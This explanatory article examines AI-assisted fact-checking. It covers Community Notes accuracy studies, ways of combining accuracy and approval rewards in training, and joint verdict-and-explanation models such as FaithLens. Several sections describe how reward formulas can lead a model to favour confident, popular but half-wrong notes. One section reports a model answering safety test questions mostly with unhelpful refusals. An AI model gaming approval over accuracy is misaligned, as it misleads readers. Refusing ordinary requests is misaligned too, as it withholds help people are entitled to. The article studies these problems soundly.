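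Wu and colleagues also had 15 models write notes for the same posts. When GPT-4.1 used the volunteers' sources for the Helpful notes, its notes passed the relevance and correctness tests 87.85 per cent of the time, compared with 75.24 per cent for the volunteers' notes. The comparison is biased towards the models because they wrote from the exact passages that the judge later checked, and GPT-4.1 also judged its own notes.

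### Why medical reviewers found almost no errors

Allen and colleagues reached a much more favourable result in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, they randomly sampled 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines, and their reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist. The reviewers agreed on accuracy for 96 per cent of the notes before resolving disagreements.

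The notes dated from December 2022 to December 2023. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that 97.5 per cent of the notes were entirely accurate, 2 per cent were partially accurate because they addressed conclusions that scientists still debate, and 0.5 per cent were inaccurate. In a sample of 205, that means 200, four and one notes respectively. Only 7 per cent of the notes relied on sources of low credibility, such as blogs and tabloids.

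Both studies can be right, because they measured different things. The medical reviewers judged whether a note was accurate and rated its sources separately for credibility. GPT-4.1 checked whether a note matched a passage from its sources. Suppose 97.5 per cent of the 634 Helpful notes in the study by Wu and colleagues were also true. About 16 would then contain an error, and at least 140 of the 157 that failed on relevance or correctness would be true but have a link that did not support them. That figure is probably too high, since a note that misreports a study makes a factual error about it. But a large part of the gap between the studies could come from bad citations rather than false claims.

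The topic of the notes also matters. One of the *JAMA* study's co-authors said that the notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation", and good sources on vaccines are easy to find. Wu and colleagues included diets, supplements and health policy, where the evidence is often thinner. If the *JAMA* sample contained notes that raters never approved, its result reflects the accuracy of what volunteers write about vaccines more than the accuracy of what raters approve. With a sample of 205, the true share of flawed notes could also be as high as about 6 per cent.

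Raters catch some errors. The *Columbia Journalism Review* examined AI-written notes and found many that were inaccurate or lacked crucial context. One said that an incident in September 2025 took place after Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, and another called him a private citizen. Raters kept both from appearing. Raters are probably much better at catching mistakes like these, which anyone who follows the news could spot in the note itself, than a misreported medical study, which is visible only to someone who opens the link.

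### Right but not approved

In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, looked for posts on X that spread false claims about the US midterm elections. Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1 per cent of them, and only 13 carried a note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). These figures imply a sample of about 188 posts. One post falsely said that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that the sample covered 27 false claims, and that posts spreading 23 of them went unflagged.

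The count shows how rarely corrections appear, but not whether raters rejected them. A note may be missing because nobody wrote one or too few people rated it. Raters may also have disagreed about the note or thought the post didn't need one. The ratings reflect a judgement only in these last two cases, so a developer who treats every missing note as a rejection will train a model on noisy labels.

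*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes how hard it is to write an accurate note in time. Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, built an AI writer that looks for requests for notes about US elections. Several models select posts, draft notes and check one another's work, and she approves each note before it goes to raters. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors. Election officials often explain an incident on Facebook or X, where people can read the explanation but the bot often can't. The bot then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere. If the rumour is about something that has just happened, somebody must first find out what happened, and on election day the officials who could do so are busy running the election.

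Many notes never receive enough ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that 54 per cent of undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, in practice the minimum for Helpful status. The lack of a verdict on these notes is not evidence against them. Among human-written notes that have at least ten ratings or a final status, 10.4 per cent are Helpful and 9 per cent Not Helpful, which leaves about four in five undecided. Some of these may also need more ratings, but raters probably disagreed about many of them.

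Before the 2024 US election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) collected 283 posts that independent fact-checkers had found false or misleading and that had at least one proposed note (The Spokesman-Review, 2024). On 229 of them, somebody had proposed an accurate and relevant note, which makes it possible to measure the raters' part alone. Raters approved such a note on only 20 of these posts. The other 209 make up 91 per cent of the posts with an accurate note, or 74 per cent of all 283. CCDH (2024) blames the need for consensus, but its count does not separate notes that divided raters from notes that few people rated.

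A rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral election is a clearer case. In June 2026, posts falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. An automated Associated Press feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before it updated his. Across the two updates he gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. County records confirmed this, and the Trump administration's own US attorney in Los Angeles called the claim false.

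DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, examined 60 notes on 29 posts that spread the rumour and drew about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked it, and none of those reached Helpful status. Nearly all of them had many ratings but lacked consensus, according to NoteTracker, a university dashboard that distinguishes notes with too few ratings from deadlocked ones. A note that one side always approves and the other always rejects gets a bridging score of zero, however good its evidence. The same rule also stopped the eight notes that defended the rumour from reaching Helpful status. DiResta chose this case because the notes had failed, so it can't show how often such deadlocks occur, but it shows that strong evidence and many ratings are sometimes not enough.

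Raters also reject accurate notes for reasons unrelated to the facts. In a study of AI-written notes published by R Street, a US think tank, raters complained most often that a note was unnecessary, often because the post had made no factual claim. That is a sensible reason to reject a note, but it doesn't show whether the note is true. Raters sometimes approve notes on posts that can't be fact-checked, too. In a sample from the 2024 US election, Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that only 67 per cent of Helpful notes were on posts that could be.

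### Experts and automatic scores

The 29 professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) regarded Community Notes and AI note writers as support for their work, not as a replacement. Professionals might seem a better guide than the crowd, but their time is scarce, so developers usually test their systems with automatic scores, which can miss what professionals care about.

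QRAFT is an AI system that writes whole fact-checking articles. Its developers first interviewed fact-checkers about what makes a good article and put their preferences into the system's instructions. One model extracts the key facts from the evidence and makes an outline, a second writes a draft, and a third sends the second questions about the draft and requests for changes. MBZUAI, the university where one of the developers studies, reports two evaluations in *New agentic framework tests whether AI can write fact-checking articles* (2026).

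In the automatic evaluation, QRAFT beat Storm, an AI system that writes long articles in stages, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that was given a single instruction to write the article. QRAFT had the highest scores for factual accuracy and the fewest invented citations. It cited more than 90 per cent of the available evidence, while GPT-4o-mini cited about 30 per cent.

In the other evaluation, professional fact-checkers read articles on 12 claims about climate change without knowing who or what had written the articles. They ranked articles by human experts first and QRAFT's second, and said that QRAFT's would need substantial editing before publication. Some of QRAFT's articles contained details irrelevant to the claim, and others presented relevant facts without explaining what those facts implied about the claim's truth.

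QRAFT was the best of the three AI systems in both evaluations, but the automatic scores did not show how far its articles were from publishable. Dhruv Sahnan, one of the developers, explains that such scores check whether the information in an article matches a reference article, while human readers may look for other things. A score that rewards the use of evidence can also favour the irrelevant details that the professionals disliked. Counting matching facts also does not test whether those facts support the verdict.

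The fact-checkers also said that they would have to check every argument in an AI draft against its sources, and that this would take nearly as long as writing the article themselves. An expert who rates a draft without doing that work could miss the same citation errors as the crowd. Twelve claims on one subject are too few to show how common these faults are.

### When ratings can stand in for accuracy

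Ratings are most useful when the claim is clear, good sources already exist and no political group has a stake in the answer. DiResta writes that Community Notes works very well on scams, cryptocurrency spam, AI-generated images, videos taken out of context and miracle cures. The *JAMA* results suggest that notes can be accurate even on a subject as political as COVID-19 vaccines, if the false claims are obvious and the evidence is easy to find. For claims like these, a developer can reasonably treat approval as a sign that the verdict is right, but still needs to check separately that the sources support the explanation.

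On partisan claims, a note's lack of approval is almost no evidence about its accuracy. Suppose a model writes four notes about the Los Angeles rumour, two accurate and two false, and receives a reward of 1 for each note that reaches Helpful status and 0 otherwise. If raters deadlock as they did in June, all four notes receive 0, so GRPO provides no signal about which were true.

Early reports about a fast-moving claim can mislead note writers and even fair-minded raters. X's AI tool for drafting notes with contributors at first checked the screenshot behind the Los Angeles rumour instead of the rumour itself. Its note, which cited NBC News and Wikipedia, said that the results showed a batch in which Pratt had gained no votes. News sites had displayed those numbers for a minute, so the note might have passed a test of faithfulness to its sources while misleading readers about the vote. The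 tool later corrected the note. A developer who trains on ratings of breaking news would need to record which version of a note people rated, and to check the verdict again once the facts were clear.

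## How can one model be trained on two objectives at once?

Readers' approval is only loosely related to accuracy, so a developer who wants both has to reward both. Because training can increase only one number at a time, the two rewards must be combined into one. Different formulas for combining them can train a model to write very different fact-checks, even when the texts and their scores are the same.

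### Three notes and the Pareto front

Suppose a model can write three notes about the same post. Here, a note's accuracy is the share of its statements that its sources support, and its acceptability is the share of readers who would rate it helpful.

| Note | Accuracy | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| A, complete but dry | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| B, readable with a few slips | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C, friendly but half wrong | 0.5 | 0.95 |

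None of the three notes beats another on both scores. They lie on the Pareto front, which *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) defines as the trade-offs where gaining on one objective means losing on another. A fourth note with an accuracy of 0.7 and an approval of 0.4 would lie behind the front, because B scores higher on both.

The front rules out bad options but doesn't settle which of the others to choose. A fact-checker should reject C, and may prefer B to A if hardly anyone accepts A. (A real fact-checker would want more than 0.8 for accuracy. The wide gaps keep the arithmetic simple.)

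Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, apply the definition to whole models and compare their average scores. This changes the picture. A model that publishes A 60 per cent of the time and C 40 per cent of the time has these averages:

accuracy: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

approval: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.56

A model that always publishes B also averages 0.8 for accuracy but only 0.5 for approval, so by this definition it isn't on the front. Yet the model with the better averages publishes, two times out of five, a note that is half wrong.

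### Four formulas

Let a be a note's accuracy and h its approval. The table shows four ways to combine them and the score each note would get.

| Method | Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.5a + 0.5h | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.725 |
| Floor of 0.75 on average accuracy, multiplier λ = 1.3 | h + λ(a − 0.75) | 0.625 | 0.565 | 0.625 |
| Gate at 0.75 | h if a ≥ 0.75, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
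| Product | a × h | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.475 |

Only the gate gives B the highest score.

The usual choice is a weighted sum of the rewards. FaithLens, a model that detects unsupported claims and explains its decisions, is also trained on a sum of rewards. A penalty, such as one for misleading persuasion, is a term with a negative weight. The weights determine how much lost accuracy a gain in approval can offset. If they are equal, a gain of 0.1 in approval makes up for a loss of 0.1 in accuracy.

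No choice of weights gives B the highest score. If the two weights add up to 1, B scores higher than A only when the weight on accuracy is below 0.5, and higher than C only when that weight is above 0.6. As the weight on accuracy increases, the highest-scoring note changes directly from C to A at about 0.565. Lee and colleagues use the standard term "supported" for the points on a front that a weighted sum can reach, and B is not one of them.

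Multiplying the two scores gives a low result for a note that does very badly on either one, because a score near zero pulls the product toward zero. But C still ranks first, because its approval score is nearly twice B's. Squaring the accuracy score before multiplying gives 0.30 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.24 for C, which puts B first, while cubing it puts A first. The exponent therefore needs as much tuning as a weight does.

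A gate counts approval only after the note has passed an accuracy test. In the three-stage test for health notes that Wu and colleagues built, for example, a note that misrepresents its source is never tested for helpfulness. When both rewards are pass-or-fail, a gate gives the same score as multiplying the two rewards, which is 1 if the note passes both tests and 0 otherwise.

Gates have two weaknesses. First, notes with accuracies of 0.1 and 0.74 both score 0, so a model that rarely passes isn't rewarded for getting closer. Developers can reduce this problem by also rewarding accuracy directly. The second weakness is more damaging: errors in the accuracy test can let through notes that should fail. If a lenient judge gives C an accuracy of 0.76, C passes the gate and earns 0.95, the highest reward.

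### What the drift penalty does to a weighted sum

If the reward is a weighted sum and β is the weight of the KL penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the best possible model has a known form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp((w_a r_a + w_h r_h)/β)

Here x is the claim with its evidence, and y is a possible note. On the right, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model writes that note, r_a and r_h are the note's rewards for accuracy and acceptability, and w_a and w_h are the weights on those rewards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the new model's probability of writing a note is the right-hand side for that note divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all possible notes.

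Suppose the starting model writes A, B and C equally often, both weights are 0.5 and β is 0.1. The exponents are 6.5, 6.5 and 7.25, so the trained model writes A 24 per cent of the time, B 24 per cent and C 51 per cent. If β is 0.01 instead, it writes C 99.9 per cent of the time. The trained model still often writes B under a strong penalty, but only because the starting model already wrote it.

The formula also shows that doubling both weights has the same effect as halving β. A developer who raises only the weight on accuracy therefore changes both the balance between the objectives and how far the model can drift from the starting model. A note that the starting model almost never writes will stay rare unless its reward is far higher than that of other notes. For example, if the starting model usually leaves out sources, a modest bonus for citing them may change little.

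### A floor on the average and a floor on every note

Instead of choosing weights, a developer can set a minimum for accuracy and ask for the most approval that this minimum allows:

maximise average h, subject to average a ≥ 0.75

The standard way to solve such a problem uses a Lagrange multiplier, the λ in the second row of the table of formulas. Training increases h + λ(a − 0.75) while adjusting λ, which rises when average accuracy is below the floor and falls when accuracy is above it. Agnihotri and colleagues derive the best model for a problem of this kind, and it has the same exponential form as before, with λ in place of a weight. The developer no longer has to guess the weight, but the method has the same weakness as a weighted sum.

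In the example, C scores highest when λ is 1.2. Average accuracy is then 0.5, which is too low, so λ rises. At 1.4, A scores highest and average accuracy is 1.0, so λ falls again. B never scores highest at any point. The best solution is to publish A and C half the time each, which gives an average accuracy of 0.75 and an average approval of 0.625. This meets the accuracy floor and beats B's approval of 0.5, but half the published notes are C, which is half wrong. The swings in λ are also a practical problem. Agnihotri (2025) writes in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that methods of this type often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly.

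Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, found the same fault in safety training, where a "cost" above zero marks a response as harmful. If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the model counts as safe, although the second response is harmful. They call this "safety compensation". Their remedy counts only violations. Applied to accuracy, it would be

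h − λ × max(0, 0.75 − a)

Notes above the floor can no longer offset notes below it. A still scores 0.3 and B still scores 0.5, while C scores 0.95 − 0.25λ, which is less than B's score once λ exceeds 1.8. In this method λ never falls during training, so it keeps growing as long as violations occur, up to a set limit.

Peng and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that limits the average harm score. Both started from Alpaca-7B, a small and now dated language model. Safe RLHF brought the average score down to −12.5, far below the limit of zero, but 9.4 per cent of its responses still scored as harmful, compared with 3.9 per cent for the new method. The new method also raised helpfulness slightly, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it. The model that produced these scores had also supplied the training signal, which makes both results look better than they are. When GPT-4 was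 used as an outside judge, it rated only 72 per cent of the new method's responses as safe, compared with 51 per cent for Safe RLHF.

Some researchers still prefer a limit on the average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that enforcing a limit on every response would make training brittle, because it would depend on the worst case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the average limit but adds a statistical guarantee, which Safe RLHF lacks, that the trained model respects it with high probability. However, a fact-checker can meet an average limit and still attach a false correction to someone's true statement. It therefore seems better to penalise each violation in training, and also to check every finished note before publication, because no training method removes all the bad ones.

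### When adding rewards hides the difference between them

GRPO, which compares each note with others written for the same claim, creates another problem. Suppose each note takes one pass-or-fail test for accuracy and one for clarity, and its reward is the number of tests it passes. An accurate but unclear note and a clear but wrong one both earn 1, so GRPO pushes the model equally hard towards both.

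Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, analysed this fault and proposed a simple remedy, which is to compare the notes on each reward separately and only then add the results:

advantage = (r_a − average r_a)/(standard deviation of r_a) + (r_h − average r_h)/(standard deviation of r_h)

A last step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of claims so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards. Any weights multiply the two fractions instead of the raw rewards.

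Take a group of four notes, two of which are clear but wrong. The table gives each note's advantage before the last step.

| Note | Rewards added first | Rewards compared separately | Clarity counts only if accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but unclear | +0.58 | +0.73 | +1.73 |
| Clear but wrong (two notes) | +0.58 | +0.42 | −0.58 |
| Unclear and wrong | −1.73 | −1.58 | −0.58 |

Separate comparison favours the accurate note, but only because accuracy is the rarer success in this group. If two notes were accurate but unclear and one were clear but wrong, the wrong note would get the larger push. The method can also fail to separate the notes at all. When every note in a group passes exactly one of the two tests, each note's two fractions are equal and opposite, so they add up to zero. Liu and colleagues present a group of this kind as one where their method restores the signal, but with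 equal weights the sum is zero there too. With a gate, shown in the last column, the clear but wrong notes become less likely.

GDPO does fix another loss of information. When a group has only two texts, GRPO gives the better one the same advantage whether it passed one more test than the other or two more. Under GDPO, passing two more tests gives it twice the advantage of passing one more.

Liu and colleagues tested these ideas on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. The length limit was much easier to meet. A small model reached nearly full marks for length within about 100 training steps, while its share of correct answers dropped. With a larger model, cutting the weight on length to three quarters or half of the original made almost no difference to how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a cut to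 a quarter had a clear effect. The larger model's results on AIME, a competition for American high-school students, were as follows.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with a gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with a gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate rewarded brevity only in correct answers. Only the combination of GDPO and the gate beat the untrained model on accuracy, but it also produced more long answers. It is plausible, though a guess, that an easy reward would also crowd out a hard one in fact-checking. A model can probably learn a polite and confident tone much faster than it can learn to get facts right, so training would favor approval over accuracy.

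A cruder fix is to subtract the average but not divide by the standard deviation. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a task where models call software tools, the model never learned the required format. Other papers have since used GDPO, including *APE* (2026), for rewriting instructions to image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for models that search for evidence before they answer. The second task is close to fact-checking, though its rewards do not include readers' reactions.

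### Several models, merged models or one steered model

A developer who doesn't know in advance how to weight the two objectives can train a separate model for each weighting and compare them. This takes a lot of computing time. Lee and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model at eleven weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, which took 102 hours on a single A100, a chip for AI training.

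Merging is cheaper. The developer trains one model for each objective and then averages their parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves:

θ = w_a θ_a + w_h θ_h

Here θ_a and θ_h are the parameters of the models trained for accuracy and acceptability, respectively. Lee and colleagues needed 18.5 hours to train the two models, and each new balance then requires only another average. But the method assumes that a model halfway between two others also behaves halfway between them, and training doesn't check this. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) compared merged models with models trained directly for the same balance. On average, the merged models came closer to the directly trained ones than the nearest already trained model did, but they missed by a wide margin at one setting, with nine tenths of the weight on helpfulness. Merging looks especially risky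 for fact-checking because training only for approval doesn't itself penalize false statements, and the merged model inherits some of the resulting behavior.

The third option is to train one model that takes the weights from its instructions. Lee and colleagues put a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before each question and reward the answer using the same weights. During training, a second procedure keeps shifting the choice of weights towards those on which the model currently performs worst. Training took nine hours. The single model matched or beat the eleven separate models on most comparisons, and it kept its lead when other reward models, not used in training, scored the same answers.

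Lee and colleagues also tested summaries of Reddit posts, with one reward for stating the main point and another for adding nothing that the post didn't contain. This is the closest of their tasks to writing an explanation from evidence. The steered model had the best overall front, but the two scores were almost independent, so there was little trade-off to manage. Steering also has the limits of the weighted sum, and no fact-checker should offer a setting that lets someone ask for "20% accurate". Weights make more sense for qualities on which readers may reasonably differ, such as length or technical detail.

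Agnihotri and colleagues instead train directly on people's choices between pairs of texts and set a minimum for every objective except the main one. They first tested this on an artificial problem where the true front was known. Setting a minimum produced results close to the true front, while training on a weighted mixture, or only on pairs where both objectives favoured the same text, missed large parts of it.

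For summaries, they used one reward for human preference and one for faithfulness to the post, and the results depended on the model. With OpenChat-3.5, their method scored 0.44 for preference and 0.42 for faithfulness, against 0.41 and 0.39 for MODPO, a common weighted-sum method. With the much smaller phi-1.5, its lead over MODPO was larger (0.47 and 0.45 against 0.31 and 0.30), but PARM, which steers a single model by weights, matched it on preference (0.47) and scored higher on faithfulness (0.49). Differences of a few hundredths are within the variation between runs.

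To allow for errors in the data, the method applies its floor to a deliberately pessimistic estimate of each secondary objective. But the floor still applies only to the average, and in practice the procedure sets it as a fraction of what the previous version of the model achieved, so it is low if that version was inaccurate. A fact-checking developer would want to set the floor independently of the previous version, at a level that an editor would accept.

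These comparisons do not settle which approach is best for fact-checking, because the steered model and the floor-based method were not tested against each other and most of the results came from automatic scoring models. Methods developed for general assistants also need care when applied to fact-checking, as one further example shows. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that training on fixed weights often settles on timid compromises, because it discourages any step that hurts one objective, even if that step would lead to a better result on all of them. Their method shrinks an objective's negative advantage whenever the other objectives gain enough. On helpfulness and harmlessness, an AI judge gave the resulting model an average of 7.5 out of 10, against 6.2 for merged models.

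With only two objectives, this leniency can work against accuracy. If a note has an advantage of −1 for accuracy and +2 for approval, the basic version of the formula multiplies the −1 by 0.24, which removes most of the penalty for being wrong when the note is popular. A developer could instead apply the leniency only to approval.

### Combining a reward that software can check with one that it cannot

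Software can check a verdict directly, but not readers' approval. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this combination of objectives in mathematics. A program checked the answer, and a language model calibrated on human ratings rated how engaging the explanation was.

One model can have a shared body and a separate output layer for each objective. Each layer learns from preferences about its objective, and the model averages the layers' predictions to choose each next word. On competition problems, this raised the engagement score from 0.50 to 0.87 and accuracy from 71.1 to 72.5 per cent. MODPO and merged models reached about the same accuracy but an engagement score of only 0.74.

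Accuracy improved much more when Shen and colleagues changed how the model wrote its answers without changing its training. At every step of a solution, the model proposed several continuations, and a second model, trained to predict which steps lead to a correct answer, chose among them. This guided search raised accuracy from 68.5 to 79.9 per cent in a slightly different setup, but engagement fell from 0.51 to 0.46. Combining the trained model with guided search gave 80.0 per cent accuracy and an engagement score of 0.86, so the gains from the two methods largely added up.

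Shen and colleagues conclude that a precise signal is most useful for choosing among candidates while the model writes, and a noisy one for training. This suggests training a fact-checking model to write clear explanations, then having it draft several and keep one that passes a check against the sources. The gains may not be as large, because checking a claim against news reports is far less reliable than checking a number.

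They also tested contradictory preferences, using pairs of answers where one was more helpful and the other more honest. Pooling all the preferences into a single training set reduced helpfulness from 0.58 to 0.34 and honesty from 0.30 to 0.07. Every method that kept the objectives separate, including MODPO and merging, improved on the untrained model in both respects. A developer who combines accuracy labels and reader ratings into a single set of "better" and "worse" notes could have the same problem.

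### Predicting whether the objectives conflict

This effort is unnecessary if the same texts score well on both objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez tested two ways to check this before training, both of which take little compute. The first is the conflict rate, the share of text pairs in which one text scores higher on one objective and the other text scores higher on the other. For the second, they had the starting model answer a set of questions, scored every answer on both objectives, and calculated the correlation between the scores.

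On HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, both measures predicted the results well. Helpfulness and correctness disagreed on only 2.7 per cent of pairs and had a correlation of 0.98. Training improved both at every weighting that Tsoi and Dönmez tried. Helpfulness and brevity disagreed on 77 per cent of pairs, and no weighting improved both.

The predictions failed on UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4. Helpfulness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.81, but every trained model scored lower on truthfulness than the starting model did. The trained models had become long-winded and repetitive, with answers of up to about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, which suggests that much of the apparent conflict came from long, repetitive answers. They trained each model only once and relied on automatic scores, so the exact figures may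 not be reliable.

The low conflict between helpfulness and correctness is encouraging, but it was found in ratings of answers to ordinary requests. Raters of political notes behave differently, as the rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral election showed. A developer can measure the conflict by taking pairs of notes on the same post and counting how often readers preferred the less accurate one. It makes sense to count partisan claims separately, because an average over all claims could hide a severe conflict on the ones that matter most.

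The training examples can also create a conflict. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that on questions designed purely to test safety, more than 30 per cent of a model's answers got the lowest score for helpfulness. Generating 64 answers to each question instead of 16 did not help, because such questions mostly prompt refusals. They therefore rewrote questions so that a good answer had to be both safe and helpful. For each question, they paired the best answer that met the safety requirement with the worst answer that did not, and trained the model to prefer the first. When they trained for both objectives together, the average score rose by 4.6 per cent.

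Fact-checking data could have the same gap. If every accurate note in the training set is about a crude scam, readers will approve of nearly all of them, and the model never has to learn how to correct someone who doesn't want to believe the correction. If every note is about a bitter partisan dispute, readers will approve of hardly any, and the model may learn that accuracy is never rewarded. The most useful examples are claims like the one about windmills, where a careful note can be right and still persuade some of the people who disagree, while a careless one will be wrong or fail to persuade them.

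## Can a model learn its verdict and its explanation together?

In the joint models built so far, learning to explain has usually kept verdicts as accurate as before or improved them. Most of these models learn to explain from examples, but one is also rewarded when its explanation leads a simulated reader to the right answer. It is much harder to tell whether any of the explanations reflect how the models actually reached their verdicts.

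### The first joint models

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, trained a model on articles from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. Each article ends with a short justification of the verdict. The articles averaged 904 words and the justifications 89. The model read a claim and its article without the justification, chose one of six labels from "true" to "pants on fire", and picked four sentences from the article as its explanation. It was trained to pick the four sentences whose wording best matched the human justification.

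Each task had its own layers on top of DistilBERT, a small language model. Between them sat "cross-stitch" layers, which let each task draw on what the other had computed:

new explanation features = α_EE × explanation features + α_EF × verdict features

A matching equation with its own weights updated the verdict features. The model learned all these weights during training. If α_EF were zero, the explanation task would use no information from the verdict task.

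Joint training raised the verdict score from 0.313 to 0.323. This score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The explanations' overlap with the human wording, measured in two-word sequences, fell slightly from 13.5 to 12.9 per cent. But people rated these explanations more informative and better overall than those from a model trained only to explain.

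A gain of 0.01 is small, and the task was easier than real fact-checking because each article's author had already settled the question. However, a good explanation makes the verdict much easier to work out. When Atanasova and colleagues gave a verdict model the human justification instead of the article, its score rose to 0.443.

*E-BART* (Brand, Roitero and colleagues, 2021) describes a single model, based on the language model BART, trained both to label a claim and to write an explanation. The journal version, *A Neural Model to Jointly Predict and Explain Truthfulness of Statements* (Roitero, Soprano and Demartini), reports that producing explanations did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the verdicts. Verdicts and explanations were also more consistent with each other when the model produced them jointly. People who read the explanations became better at spotting misinformation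 but also more sceptical about claims, which helps only when the claims are false.

### How FaithLens learns

In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to decide whether a document supports a claim and to explain the decision. In one test case, the claim is that the film *Tom and Jerry: A Nutcracker Tale* came out in 1940, but the document gives the year as 2007. The model does not search for evidence, so it covers only the last two steps of a fact-check.

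The existing training data had labels but no explanations, so for each of 35,554 claims, Si and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a much larger model, write a chain of thought (its working notes), an explanation for readers and a label. They then applied three filters.

- **Correct label.** They discarded an example if DeepSeek's label differed from the one in the dataset. This removed 14,258 examples, or 40 per cent. DeepSeek's model did well on the test sets, so some of these examples probably had wrong or ambiguous labels.
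- **Useful explanation.** They measured how probable Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were about to train, found the correct label after reading the document, the claim and the chain of thought. Then they added the explanation and measured again. They kept the example only if the explanation made the correct label more probable, which removed another 4,363.
- **Variety.** They sorted the examples into ten clusters by meaning and took the most central one from each. A candidate stayed only if showing it to the model as a worked example made the correct label more probable for at least five of those ten. This removed 5,004.

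The remaining 11,929 examples served for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning followed on 16,714 other claims, using GRPO with seven answers per claim and this reward:

R = R_pred + R_exp + R_format

Each term is 1 or 0. R_pred is 1 if the verdict is correct, and R_format is 1 if the answer has the required layout. For R_exp, a "novice", which is an untrained copy of the same Llama model, reads the document, the claim and the explanation, and gives its own verdict. R_exp is 1 if that verdict is correct.

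An explanation that convinces the novice of a wrong verdict earns nothing, so the reward does not favour persuasion for its own sake. But because the terms are added, a wrong verdict with an explanation that leads the novice to the right one earns 2, the same as a correct verdict with a misleading explanation. Counting R_exp only when the verdict is correct would cut the reward for the wrong verdict to 1.

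### What each part of the training added

Si and colleagues removed parts of the training one at a time. Verdict scores are the average macro-F1, out of 100, on 12 test sets. Explanation scores are GPT-4.1's ratings of readability, helpfulness and informativeness, given only to explanations that came with a correct verdict.

| Version | Verdicts | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 56.3 | 71.9 |
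| FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| Without the novice reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Without any reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Without supervised fine-tuning | 83.4 | 88.1 |
| Without the three filters | 81.2 | 82.3 |

Reinforcement learning without the novice reward improved the verdicts by 3.1 points but the explanations by only 0.9. Adding the novice reward improved the explanations by another 5.7 points and the verdicts by 0.7. In this case, rewarding the explanation did not reduce accuracy. Si and colleagues did not remove the verdict reward or the format reward separately, so it remains unclear whether the novice reward alone would have taught the model to give correct verdicts.

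FaithLens slightly outscored GPT-5.2, a far larger model from late 2025 that scored 86.1. Checking about 1,200 claims cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. Some of FaithLens's lead over other commercial models came from how Si and colleagues prompted them. OpenAI's o1 scored 76.8 with instructions alone but 85.1 when the prompt included a few worked examples.

GPT-4.1 rated GPT-5.2's explanations higher than FaithLens's, at 94.4 against 90.4. Three students compared 120 explanations from FaithLens with ones from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They found FaithLens more informative in 47 per cent of cases and less informative in 12 per cent, and the results for helpfulness were similar. FaithLens did slightly worse on readability, winning 15 per cent of comparisons and losing 23 per cent. All these ratings measure approval, although the reward was meant to make explanations easier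 to understand.

### What the novice reward measures

An explanation can help the novice just by giving the answer. The published explanation for the *Tom and Jerry* claim ends with the statement that the claim contains information the document does not substantiate. The novice could copy its verdict from that statement without following the argument about the dates. If it always did this, R_exp would be 1 whenever the stated verdict was correct, and would provide almost no information beyond R_pred.

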